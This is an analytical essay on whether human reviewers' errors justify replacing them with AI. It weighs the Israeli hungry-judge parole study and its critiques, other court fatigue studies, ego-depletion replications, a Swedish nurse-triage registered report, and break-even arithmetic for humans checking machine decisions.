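# How strong is the evidence that human reviewers are unreliable enough to remove?

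## When unreliability would justify removing a reviewer

Courts, hospitals, insurers and scientific journals rely on people to judge cases one at a time. A parole judge decides whether a prisoner goes free, and a nurse on a telephone line decides how soon the caller needs a doctor. Software now makes or recommends many of these judgements, and in some workplaces people check the software's decisions instead of deciding cases themselves. A human reviewer is someone who makes a judgement about an individual case, or checks one made by another person or a machine, before it takes effect. Researchers have documented reviewers' errors for decades. Some writers use this research to make the removal argument, which is that a machine should decide without human reviewers because they are unreliable.

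Inforrm's *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026) is the edited text of an opening speech from a debate at a media law conference. It includes the line "An AI judge does not get hungry", which alludes to a famous study of parole decisions before and after meals. A footnote acknowledges that other researchers contest the study. The speech argues one side of the debate, and a closing note warns that the views may not be the authors' own. But people also make this argument in earnest. In 2017 the economist Jennifer Doleac responded to worries about biased algorithms by saying that humans are biased too, and hungry judges were among her examples. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, quotes her and calls the reference "AI lore" because it appears so often in writing on law and AI.

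A more careful version of the argument, from medicine, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. The physician and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argued that for cognitive work such as diagnosis, AI alone will probably outperform both doctors alone and doctors working with AI. Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, has published the opening of the essay. Its strongest claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that people who stay in the loop to correct the AI are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that "physicians have to be in the loop".

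The JAMA essay is better built than the speech because it compares doctors with a machine and then asks what happens when the two work together. Human mistakes on their own don't get anyone to removal. Five things have to hold:

- Reviewers err often on the cases in question.
- The errors come from the person, and not from the working conditions or a flawed way of measuring error.
- The machine alone errs less on the same cases, once one counts what each kind of error costs.
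- A reviewer added to the machine spoils more than they repair.
- Removing the reviewer loses nothing else of value.

A story about hungry judges, even a true one, supports only the claim that reviewers err often.

### What kind of error, and whose

An error is a judgement that differs from the right answer, as when a nurse tells a caller who is having a heart attack to rest at home. Bias is error that leans in one direction. USApp's *Book Review*, which discusses the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives the example of a judge who is harsher towards defendants from another community. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same, as when two judges would give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge would give different sentences on different days.

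The usual measure of total error is the average squared miss, which equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. The Los Angeles Review of Books, reviewing *Noise*, divides noise into level noise (some judges are harsher overall), pattern noise (judges differ in which cases they treat harshly) and occasion noise (mood, weather, time of day). Suppose the right sentence is five years. Three judges who give three, five and seven years have no bias as a group, and their average squared miss is about 2.7. A machine that gives seven years every time has no noise, but its average squared miss is 4. So consistency is an advantage only if the consistent answer is close enough to the right one. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes *Noise* on this point, for treating AI as a silver bullet because automation is consistent.

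All of this assumes that someone can look up the right answer, which is often impossible. Disagreement between two referees about a manuscript shows that there is noise, but without a standard for what a good review is, we can't tell which of them erred or whether a machine would err less. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that the same problem applies to AI review, because even a better model can't be shown to evaluate papers reliably without a valid reference standard to test it on. A flawed standard can make human reviewers look worse than they are, and can make a machine trained on it look better than it is.

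Then there is the question of where an error comes from. Four terms recur in the evidence:

Decision fatigue is a proposed effect in which having already made many decisions makes later ones worse. An example would be a judge who refuses the fortieth request of the day after granting an equally strong one that morning, if the earlier decisions caused the refusal. Vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as monitoring goes on, as when a baggage screener spots a knife in the first ten minutes but misses the same knife in the second hour.

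Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) illustrates its two forms with pilots. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because an automated system recommends it, even though instruments in view contradict the recommendation, commits an error of commission. A pilot who misses a drift in altitude because the autopilot gave no alert commits an error of omission. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants, as when a plant operator compares a sensor with the gauge once a month although the sensor fails every week. Automation bias and complacency overlap a good deal, and a pilot who never looks at the gauges shows both.

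Jovchevski and colleagues add a condition that matters for blame. An error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within the reviewer's reach, and they exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If a hospital allows thirty seconds for each scan and the checking is poor, that is mostly evidence about the time limit rather than the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case human control as the strongest and slowest kind, and says it "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". It lists what reviewers need to avoid this, including training on cases known to be wrong and the authority to override without damage to their careers. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked dimension of human oversight.

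How much overwork as a cause of unreliability weakens the case for removing reviewers depends on whether their working conditions will change. If a court will never hire more judges, the fair comparison is between its overworked judges and the machine. Even then, the performance of overworked people should not be treated as the limit of what people can do.

### Deciding and checking

Most of the popular evidence is about people making decisions themselves, but the policy question is increasingly about people checking a machine's decisions, which takes different abilities. A radiologist who is good at finding tumours unaided may still accept a machine's wrong "all clear". A mediocre decision-maker could be a useful checker, provided their mistakes fall on different cases from the machine's. So decision fatigue in judges, if it is real, is weak evidence about how many of an algorithm's mistakes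 the same judges would catch.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats good oversight as intervening when outputs are wrong and trusting the system when it works, and it counts errors the human introduces among the risks. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight personnel from users, so the person checking the tool need not be the one using it. For example, a loan officer may work with credit scores while a colleague monitors them for discrimination.

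The medical dispute shows how easily deciding can be confused with checking. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) presents Wachter's reservations alongside a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who write that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. That figure supports the claim that reviewers err often, but it needs to be compared with the total number of cases and with a machine's record on the same patients. Their better evidence is a study of 461 real patient visits, in which an AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. The doctors then saw the patients and had access to the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were still worse. The study compares doctors and the AI on the same cases, as the argument requires. But having access to a recommendation is different from being told to check it, so the result is better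 evidence of how well doctors decide than of how well they check.

Designers of review systems sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that human reviewers are always right. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) makes this assumption when working out which cases a machine should pass to people. The assumption is explicit and deliberate, and it simplifies the mathematics, but it leaves out how often reviewers err, which is the quantity in dispute.

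### The break-even condition

Whether a checker helps is a matter of arithmetic, given three quantities. Let *a* be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right alone. The catch rate *c* is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate *s* is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Across all cases the reviewer repairs (1 − *a*)*c* and spoils *as*, so review raises accuracy only if

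(1 − *a*)*c* > *as*

which is the same as *s* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*.

If a machine is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, it gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer who catches 30% of its errors corrects 30 of them. That reviewer lowers accuracy if they spoil more than 30 of the 900 correct outputs, or 3.3%. If the machine is right 99% of the time, it gets 10 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects 3, and the limit falls to 3 of the 990 correct outputs, or about 0.3%. The limit falls even though the reviewer is no worse, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

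Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the same two quantities "opportunity" (the human is right and the AI wrong) and "risk" (the reverse). They had people and AI models answer 3,957 safety-related questions separately. For the model Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% of items and the risk 15.5%, so always taking the human answer instead of Sonnet's would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone. That gap is the room for complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. It can be large even when humans have a poor record overall.

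Accuracy weights all errors equally, which few people would want in a hospital or a parole board. Let *L* be the loss from a machine error that stands and *F* the loss from a false override. Review then reduces total loss only if (1 − *a*)*cL* > *asF*. If *L* is twenty times *F*, review reduces total loss as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than twenty correct outputs for each error caught. The table keeps the catch rate at 30%.

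| Machine accuracy | Highest tolerable false-override rate, equal losses | The same, if a missed error costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

Emanuel's case is in the bottom row. He told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to add errors than to find them. At that accuracy, the limit is severe when losses are equal, at 3 spoiled outputs in 9,990, but it rises to 60 when losses are twenty to one. His inference also depends on how often doctors overrule a machine they know to be that good, which arithmetic cannot establish. A reviewer who always defers to the machine has a catch rate and a false-override rate of zero, and costs only their wages. Automation bias lowers both rates. Its opposite, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss as algorithm aversion,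 leads people to reject sound advice after seeing a system fail, which raises the false-override rate.

There is also little reason to expect the catch rate to stay at 30% as machines improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points to evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. If the catch rate fell to 10% at 99% accuracy, the limit under equal losses would drop from 0.3% to 0.1%.

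The calculation should also include the reviewer's time. If *t* is the value of that time per case, review is worthwhile when (1 − *a*)*cL* − *asF* > *t*. Suppose a machine is 99% accurate, and its reviewer has a catch rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 1%. An uncaught error carries a loss of 20 units and a false override a loss of 1. In 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 3 errors and creates about 10, so accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.3%, but the total loss also falls by about 50 units (60 minus 10). Review makes this system less accurate but also less harmful, and it is worthwhile if the reviewer's time per case is valued at less than a twentieth of the loss from a false override. This result depends largely on the ratio of 20 to 1, which is a judgement about harm and cannot be derived from accuracy studies.

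Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking stops saving time. In his example, a defect, if present, takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, while an escaped defect wastes 600 minutes. The first minute of checking has a one-in-five chance of finding a defect that exists, which would save 590 minutes. On average, that minute therefore saves more time than it takes only if the machine's error rate is above 5/590, about 0.85%. The model leaves out false overrides, and including them would raise the threshold.

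In the same model, the catch rate depends on how long the reviewer spends checking. Just under two minutes finds 30% of defects and ten minutes finds 86%, so a low catch rate may reflect the time allowed as much as the reviewer's ability. Before removing the reviewer, an organisation also has to establish that the machine's error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that this would take 352 audited drafts in a row without a single defect, because a machine with an error rate of 0.85% would manage such a run about one time in twenty.

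### What else the reviewer does

A reviewer may contribute more than accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that the physicians Parsons and Rodman believe AI cannot assume responsibility for weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome, however accurate it becomes. Wachter grants that AI will often beat doctors on a curated set of facts, and that doctors may get in the way, but he objects that Emanuel and his co-authors neglect what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment. Emanuel and Baker-Butler ask in reply whether those contributions would outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping physicians involved.

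If accountability is a reason to keep human reviewers, defenders of review should say how many extra errors they would accept for it. They should also show that the reviewer can provide it, since a clerk who approves a file every few seconds is accountable in name only.

### When a claim about reviewers has survived

The studies behind the argument for removing reviewers vary widely in quality, so their claims need a common test. A replication tests a finding again on new data, with the same or a stronger design. Rechecking the original records can expose a mistake, but it cannot show that the effect exists anywhere else.

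Preregistration counts in a study's favour because researchers who publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data cannot try twenty analyses and report the one that worked. For any claim about fatigue, it matters even more that the order of cases is random or as good as random. If clerks schedule the weakest applications last, approvals will fall over the day even if no reviewer is tired. Chatziathanasiou treats such ordering as the crucial condition for inferring causation from a pattern like this.

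The new effect should also be similar in size to the old one. Chatziathanasiou notes that psychological effects tend to shrink after their first report. An effect a tenth as large may be real but give no reason to replace anybody. Finally, there should be evidence for the stated mechanism. If decision fatigue is the cause, the number of earlier decisions should matter and rest should restore performance. If the hour of the day predicts the outcome just as well whether or not the person has been making decisions, something else is probably the cause.

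Few studies meet the whole standard, and some parts of it matter more than others. A field study of many thousands of decisions, in which nobody chose the order of the cases, deserves more trust about fatigue, even if it wasn't preregistered, than a preregistered experiment on forty students.

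## The Israeli parole boards and the hungry judge effect

The evidence for the hungry judge effect comes from 1,112 real rulings, and the main dispute is whether the order of the cases was random. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers fifty days of rulings by eight judges on two Israeli parole boards, which handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. Each judge sat with a criminologist and a social worker, heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

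A late-morning snack break and a lunch break split the day into three sessions. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern held after Danziger and colleagues controlled for the severity of the crime, previous imprisonments, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of their sessions than at the end.

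Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges get tired as they make decisions and default to the status quo, keeping the prisoner in prison. The proposed mechanism is ego depletion, the idea that choices and self-control use up a limited mental resource. Approvals took longer than refusals (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and came with longer written rulings, so refusing looked like the easier option. But the researchers did not measure hunger or tiredness, and since every break included a meal, they could not separate the effects of eating and resting.

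### How the finding entered the debate about AI

Daniel Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal, described it the same year in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. By October 2021 the paper had 1,415 citations on Google Scholar. Chatziathanasiou found the effect mentioned in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI in law, and notes that far-right populists in Germany have used it to demand a "diet" for judges, meaning less funding.

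Chatziathanasiou's main example is Doleac's essay *Let Computers Be the Judge*, in which she responds to worries about biased software by writing that judges' decisions "are far less favorable just before lunch". This implies that the software may be biased, but less so than a judge whose rulings depend on when they last ate. Chatziathanasiou objects that almost any intervention looks like an improvement on a court that arbitrary, even one that introduces its own errors.

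The argument for removing human reviewers depends on the effect being large. If a prisoner's chance of parole really falls from 65% to zero within a couple of hours, the time of the hearing matters more than almost anything in the prisoner's file.

### The order of the cases

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal later in 2011. They had interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and collected their own data. They reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners made up about a third of all cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their best cases first.

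Danziger and colleagues answered that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, that few lawyers had several clients on the same day, and that the decline remained when they added legal representation to the analysis. Chatziathanasiou finds the answer vague. Danziger and colleagues did not report whether adding legal representation made the decline smaller, and they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the fifty days.

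Still, on the critics' own numbers, legal representation alone cannot explain the whole decline. If every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and every prisoner at the end had none, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, a drop of 20 points rather than the observed 65. Lawyers putting their strongest clients first could add to this drop, but nobody had measured whether they did.

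### The size of the effect

The psychologist Daniel Lakens dismissed the finding in a 2017 blog post because the effect is too big to be plausible. Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For the parole curve, *d* is nearly 2, which Lakens compared to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. If hunger affected people this strongly, he wrote, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45".

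Laboratory studies of ego depletion have not found an effect nearly that large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, cites a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, in which the effect size was *d* = 0.04. He acknowledges that a morning of parole hearings may tire people more than a laboratory task does.

Danziger and colleagues had given a partial answer years earlier, in the supplement to their paper. Their famous graph covers the first 95% of the cases in each session. If it covered only the first 80%, the drop would be about 45 points instead of 65. They suggested this might be why staff hadn't noticed the pattern. Of the 16 board members they surveyed, 15 believed that the order of cases made no difference.

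A drop of 45 points is still enormous. Lakens makes a strong case that hunger or tiredness is not the whole cause, but a weaker case against the decline itself, because factors other than the judge's state of mind can produce part of a curve like this.

### A judge who only watches the clock

Glöckner found one candidate by simulating a judge who never tires and decides every case correctly, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. The simulation works as follows:

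1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve approval, as in the real data.
2. Give each case a length. Approvals average 7.37 minutes and refusals 5.21, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes.
3. Let the judge work through the queue until the next case would bring the session to 60 minutes. That case opens the next session instead.
4. Calculate the share of approvals at each position in a session.

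Suppose the judge has heard ten cases in 54 minutes. If the next prisoner deserves a refusal, the case takes about five minutes and the judge can hear it before lunch. If the prisoner deserves approval, it takes about seven, so the judge hears it after lunch. The eleventh ruling of the session can therefore only be a refusal, and an approval will open the next session, even though the judge has treated nobody more harshly.

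Real cases vary in length, so the sorting is less strict than this. With five minutes left before the break, 12% of approvals and 46% of refusals still fit. Out of 100 possible next cases, 36 deserve approval and 64 deserve refusal, but only about 4 of the approvals and 29 of the refusals fit. Approvals are therefore only about one in eight of the cases the judge can still hear. Of the 67 cases that don't fit, 32 are approvals, so a session that starts with one of these cases starts with an approval nearly half the time. The share of approvals falls before the break and jumps after it, even though the judge's standards stay the same.

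The simulated judge needs to know only roughly how long a case will take, not how it will end, and the thickness of the file might be enough for that. Danziger and colleagues had written in their original paper that judges knew nothing about the next case before the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore ran another version, in which the judge has no foresight and stops only after a case has run past the limit. The decline disappeared, but it returned, at about 15 points, when he made similar rulings slightly more likely to follow each other and dropped the last 5% of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. Because approvals take longer, the case that runs past the limit and ends the session is more often an approval, and dropping it removes approvals from the end of the curve.

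Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, but he acknowledges that it doesn't explain the whole pattern. His simulated sessions start at about 45% approvals, while the real ones started at 65%. The real judges were also lenient first thing in the morning, when no cases could have been postponed from an earlier session that day.

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) later obtained the original data. In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, they reproduced the decline and tested whether mental depletion explains it. If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be less likely to grant the next one. In the pooled data, approvals instead tended to follow approvals, though the results were more mixed when they analysed the judges separately. They found little support for the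 depletion theory but leave open that some broader kind of fatigue is at work.

### New data from the same boards

The best evidence that the curve reflects something real comes from Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. The team analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests, using newly collected case files from the same setting that dated from 2005, 2006 and 2008.

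The parole rate fell from about 60% early in a session to about 30% late in it. With controls for the prisoner's record, the judge and whether a lawyer was present, each additional case since the last break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. The median prisoner was fourth or fifth in line, and so had a chance of parole four to six points lower than the first prisoner's.

Meier and colleagues also tested the older objections. They confirmed Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's point that prisoners heard early in a session more often had lawyers. The first three were 17 percentage points more likely to have one, and having a lawyer was associated with an 18-point higher chance of parole. Multiplying the two differences gives about 3 points, a small part of the decline. Glöckner's account implies that long cases should cluster at the start of sessions, but Meier and colleagues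 found practically no link between a case's position and its length. The decline shrank when they left out the first three or the last three cases, but did not disappear.

This counts as a replication, and it makes Chatziathanasiou's 2022 verdict that there is no hungry judge effect look too strong. But outsiders can't easily check the result because a confidentiality agreement prevents the team from distributing the data, and the description of how cases were ordered has changed. In the 2011 account, the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when the lawyers arrived. In the 2025 account, which comes from officials, the prison service set the order at random, and late vans and lawyers sometimes disturbed it.

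Prisoners heard later were also more likely to end up back in prison, by about one point for each place in the queue. Meier and colleagues conclude that longer imprisonment made these people more likely to reoffend. But the data would look the same if prisoners who were worse risks to begin with tended to come last, and in that case the judges would have been right to refuse more of them. Meier and colleagues reply that the recorded differences between early and late prisoners are small, and calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much to account for the whole decline. This is reassuring, but it assumes that the recorded facts are a good guide to the unrecorded ones.

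### Other courts

Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found a smaller effect in a much larger American study, *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, which covered 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in one large city between 2010 and 2015. An arraignment is a defendant's first hearing after arrest, at which the judge either releases the person or, usually, sets bail.

The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 in the morning. Most of that drop occurred because defendants' charges and criminal records varied with the time of day. After adjustment for these differences, release rates fell by about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and by about 6 again between 6pm and 9:15pm. They stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

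Meals made no visible difference. Release rates were 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before it, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 3. This comparison is stronger than the one across the morning, because it is close to chance whether a case falls just before or just after a fixed lunch break. A recovery as large as the Israeli one would have been obvious. Judges also didn't agree with prosecutors more often as a session went on, though one would expect them to if they were saving effort.

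Traffic judges in Arkansas showed a larger decline, but only at arraignment. Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, used records of 16,513 charges that reached a hearing in Pulaski County in 2019 and 2020. At arraignment, where a typical case took about a minute, the dismissal rate fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end. They found no such decline at trial, but only 1,793 charges got that far, so they could have missed a modest effect. They had also expected fines to rise as judges tired, but detected no change.

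Hemrajani and Hobert had predicted that fatigue would appear in fast, low-stakes decisions. The stakes at arraignment are low because a driver whose charge survives can still contest it at trial. Court staff told them the order of cases was random, but Hemrajani and Hobert can't identify the cause and mention that judges may have been working to a quota.

There is less evidence on bail. In *Tired Judges?*, Torres and Williams (2022) observed 284 bail hearings before two judges in two New Jersey jurisdictions and measured fatigue by the order of cases and the length of the session. They linked fatigue to the bail amounts both judges set, but to less engagement with the hearing for only one of them. Shroff and Vamvourellis report that Torres and Williams found no sign that fatigue changed how often the judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations. Two judges are too few to say much about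 judges in general.

At least one study found the opposite pattern. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges, by Plonsky and others, in which applicants earlier in the day did worse.

### Sleep, heat and fasting

Writers who cite the hungry judges often add other findings about judges' bodies and moods, including one about sleep. Kyoungmin Cho, Christopher Barnes and Cristiano Guanara compared American sentences from 1992 to 2003 and found that those given on the Monday after the clocks go forward were about 5% longer than those given on the Mondays a week before and a week after. According to PsyPost's *Judges dole out longer sentences when they are sleep deprived* (2016), the researchers found no effect on the other days of that week, and none in autumn, when people gain an hour.

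Twelve years of data contain only twelve such Mondays, however many sentences the judges gave on each, so a few unusual days could produce a difference of 5%. Chatziathanasiou groups this study with others that he thinks were designed mainly to produce sensational results and have methodological problems. He credits the legal scholar Holger Spamann with regularly debunking such work.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of temperature. Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported in 2019 that judges are less lenient on hot days. Spamann responded in 2020 with a comment titled *No, Judges Are Not Influenced by Outdoor Temperature (or Other Weather)*. Meier and colleagues still cite both the sleep and the temperature findings as signs that tired or ill-tempered judges rule more harshly.

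Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen reported in 2023 that judges became more lenient when they fasted during Ramadan, the opposite of the hungry judge effect. Fasting ought to be the most direct test of hunger, but the Ramadan fast also has a religious meaning that a late lunch lacks, which may encourage mercy regardless of hunger. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hunger by itself makes judges harsh.

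### What is left of the argument for automation

Doleac's claim departs from the best evidence, which shows that judges in one American city release about six percentage points fewer defendants by the end of the morning and that the release rate does not rise after lunch. Time of day seems to have some effect in some courts, but the effect is mostly small and differs between courts and even between sessions, and nobody has shown that hunger causes it. The famous Israeli parole curve is not a sound basis for handing judges' decisions to software.

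The effect also looks small next to other sources of noise. If release rates fall steadily by 6 points over a session, this adds a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Shroff and Vamvourellis found a standard deviation of almost 10 points between judges for cases with identical recorded characteristics. Noise adds to total error in proportion to its square, so which judge a defendant got mattered roughly thirty times as much as when in the session the case was heard.

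Even if taken at face value, the original curve does not show which rulings were wrong. The judges may have refused parole too often at the end of a session or granted it too often at the start. None of the court studies compared judges with a machine on the same cases or had judges check a machine's recommendations.

If a court finds that its rulings drift during the day, it can try less drastic remedies first. Hemrajani and Hobert recommend limiting continuous hours of judging, training judges to notice their own fatigue, and recording when each hearing starts and ends, which most American courts don't do. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks, but release rates stayed flat around lunch in the city Shroff and Vamvourellis studied, which is a reason to test breaks before relying on them.

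## Nurses' triage calls and the test of decision fatigue

Parole and court rulings can change over a session, but court records alone can't establish that tiredness is the cause. The best test of decision fatigue so far is a study of a Swedish medical helpline, which found almost no sign of it in nurses' decisions. Many studies of doctors do seem to show decision fatigue, but most can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of running late.

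### Ego depletion in the laboratory

The usual explanation for decision fatigue is ego depletion, a theory that Roy Baumeister and other psychologists introduced in 1998. Danziger and colleagues suggested it as the explanation for the parole rulings. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) compares the limited mental resource in this theory to a muscle that tires with use.

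Psychologists usually test the theory with two tasks in a row. Half the participants start with a task that demands self-control, and the other half with an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, on which the first group should do worse if the theory is right. In a common choice of first task, all participants cross out every letter e in a text until this becomes a habit. The control group then carries on, while the other group follows a more complicated rule about which e's to cross out.

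In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the published experiments and found an effect of *d* = 0.62, which means a randomly chosen "depleted" participant does worse than a randomly chosen control participant about 67% of the time. But Evan Carter and colleagues later found signs that small studies had inflated the average, as happens when journals publish only the small studies that find an effect. Their corrected estimate was close to zero.

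Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, describe the 23-laboratory replication they then led to settle the matter, which is the study Glöckner cites. Its effect of *d* = 0.04 lowers the 67% to 51%. All but one of the laboratories had expected a substantial effect, but only three found an effect that differed from zero, and one of those was opposite to the predicted direction.

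Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that this replication left out the habit-forming stage, so participants had "nothing to override". Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reanalysed the data and found some support for the complaint. The two groups gave almost the same ratings of their own fatigue. Within the group that did the harder task, people who reported more effort did worse on the second task, but effort was the only one of the four ratings Dang tested that showed this pattern. People who struggle with one attention task may also struggle with the next, whether or not the first has worn them out.

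Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that participants still had to suppress the urge to respond to every letter e, and that many earlier experiments that found depletion used tasks of similar length. If a few minutes of this kind of work can't deplete anyone, many of the original positive results need another explanation.

Vohs led another test, with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 participants. Twenty of the laboratories brought back the habit-forming stage, and there some analyses showed a small effect on how long people kept trying to trace figures, some of which were impossible. In the other 16, the second task was to guess such things as the number of seeds in a watermelon, and there was no effect. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, call the results inconclusive. They doubt that such guessing takes any self-control, and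 they suspect that up to 15 minutes of crossing out e's bored the control group so much that it was depleted as well.

Each of these objections is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what result would count against the theory. Englert and Bertrams acknowledge that researchers don't agree on which tasks require self-control or how long a task must last to deplete anyone.

Decision fatigue could still exist without ego depletion. Hagger and Chatzisarantis still believe that something like cognitive fatigue is real, and crossing out letters for a few minutes is a poor substitute for a day at work. *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue* (2026) describes a newer account, in which mental fatigue is a signal that attention might be better directed elsewhere. On this view, a doctor at the end of a shift can still think hard but is less willing to. The laboratory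 failures don't rule this out, and testing it requires data from people at work.

### The Swedish helpline

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before the researchers see the results. The researchers first explored 203,100 older judgements from the same helpline to find fair comparisons. They got access to the new records only after the journal accepted their hypotheses and analysis plan in May 2024.

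Callers to the helpline, 1177 direct, describe a medical problem to a specialist nurse, who rates its urgency on five levels from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours, with little time between them. Calls reach the nurses in a practically random order, so they can't leave the easy cases until last. The same nurses work both morning and later shifts, which overlap in the afternoon.

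This overlap provided the main comparison. Between 1pm and 5pm, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and handled about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked for about 35 minutes and handled four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients. For the second comparison, Andersson and colleagues compared runs of at least five calls in quick succession before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with similar runs after it.

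They predicted that tired nurses would more often fall back on their personal default, the rating they most often give for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, because sending a caller on to a doctor is safe and avoids further questions.

The new records covered 174 nurses and 231,076 calls. Patients made 160,357 of the calls, and 143,970 of those received an urgency rating. The main tests each used only 2,779 to 9,648 calls, because most calls fell outside the two comparisons.

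| Prediction | Comparison | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher urgency | End of shift against start | *d* = 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Higher urgency | Before a break against after | *d* = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |
| More default ratings | End of shift against start | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| More default ratings | Before a break against after | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |

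A Bayes factor of 22 means that the data are 22 times as likely if there is no effect as under the fatigue hypothesis. That ratio depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows for. Andersson and colleagues report using a prior with a standard deviation of 10 points, for ratings that run only from 0 to 4. This prior allows for absurdly large effects, which makes any small effect look unlikely under the fatigue hypothesis. With a standard deviation of 0.28 points, which matches the effect they designed the study to detect, the first row of the table would give a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is practically neutral.

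At the end of a shift, nurses rated calls as more urgent by an estimated 0.07 points, the equivalent of 7 calls in 100 moving up one level. The upper limit of the interval is about 14 in 100. Before breaks, urgency was lower by about 6 in 100. The study was designed to detect a change of 28 in 100, and the data rule out anything that large. A change of that size is half the effect that two of the same researchers had reported in orthopaedic surgeons, who scheduled about 40% of their first patients for an operation but only 20% of their last. So the helpline data are strong evidence against a large effect, but a small one is still possible.

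In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am, 19.3% at around 6pm and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues note that someone could have presented this rise in good faith as evidence of decision fatigue. They think a more likely explanation is that different people call in the evening, when many primary care clinics are closed.

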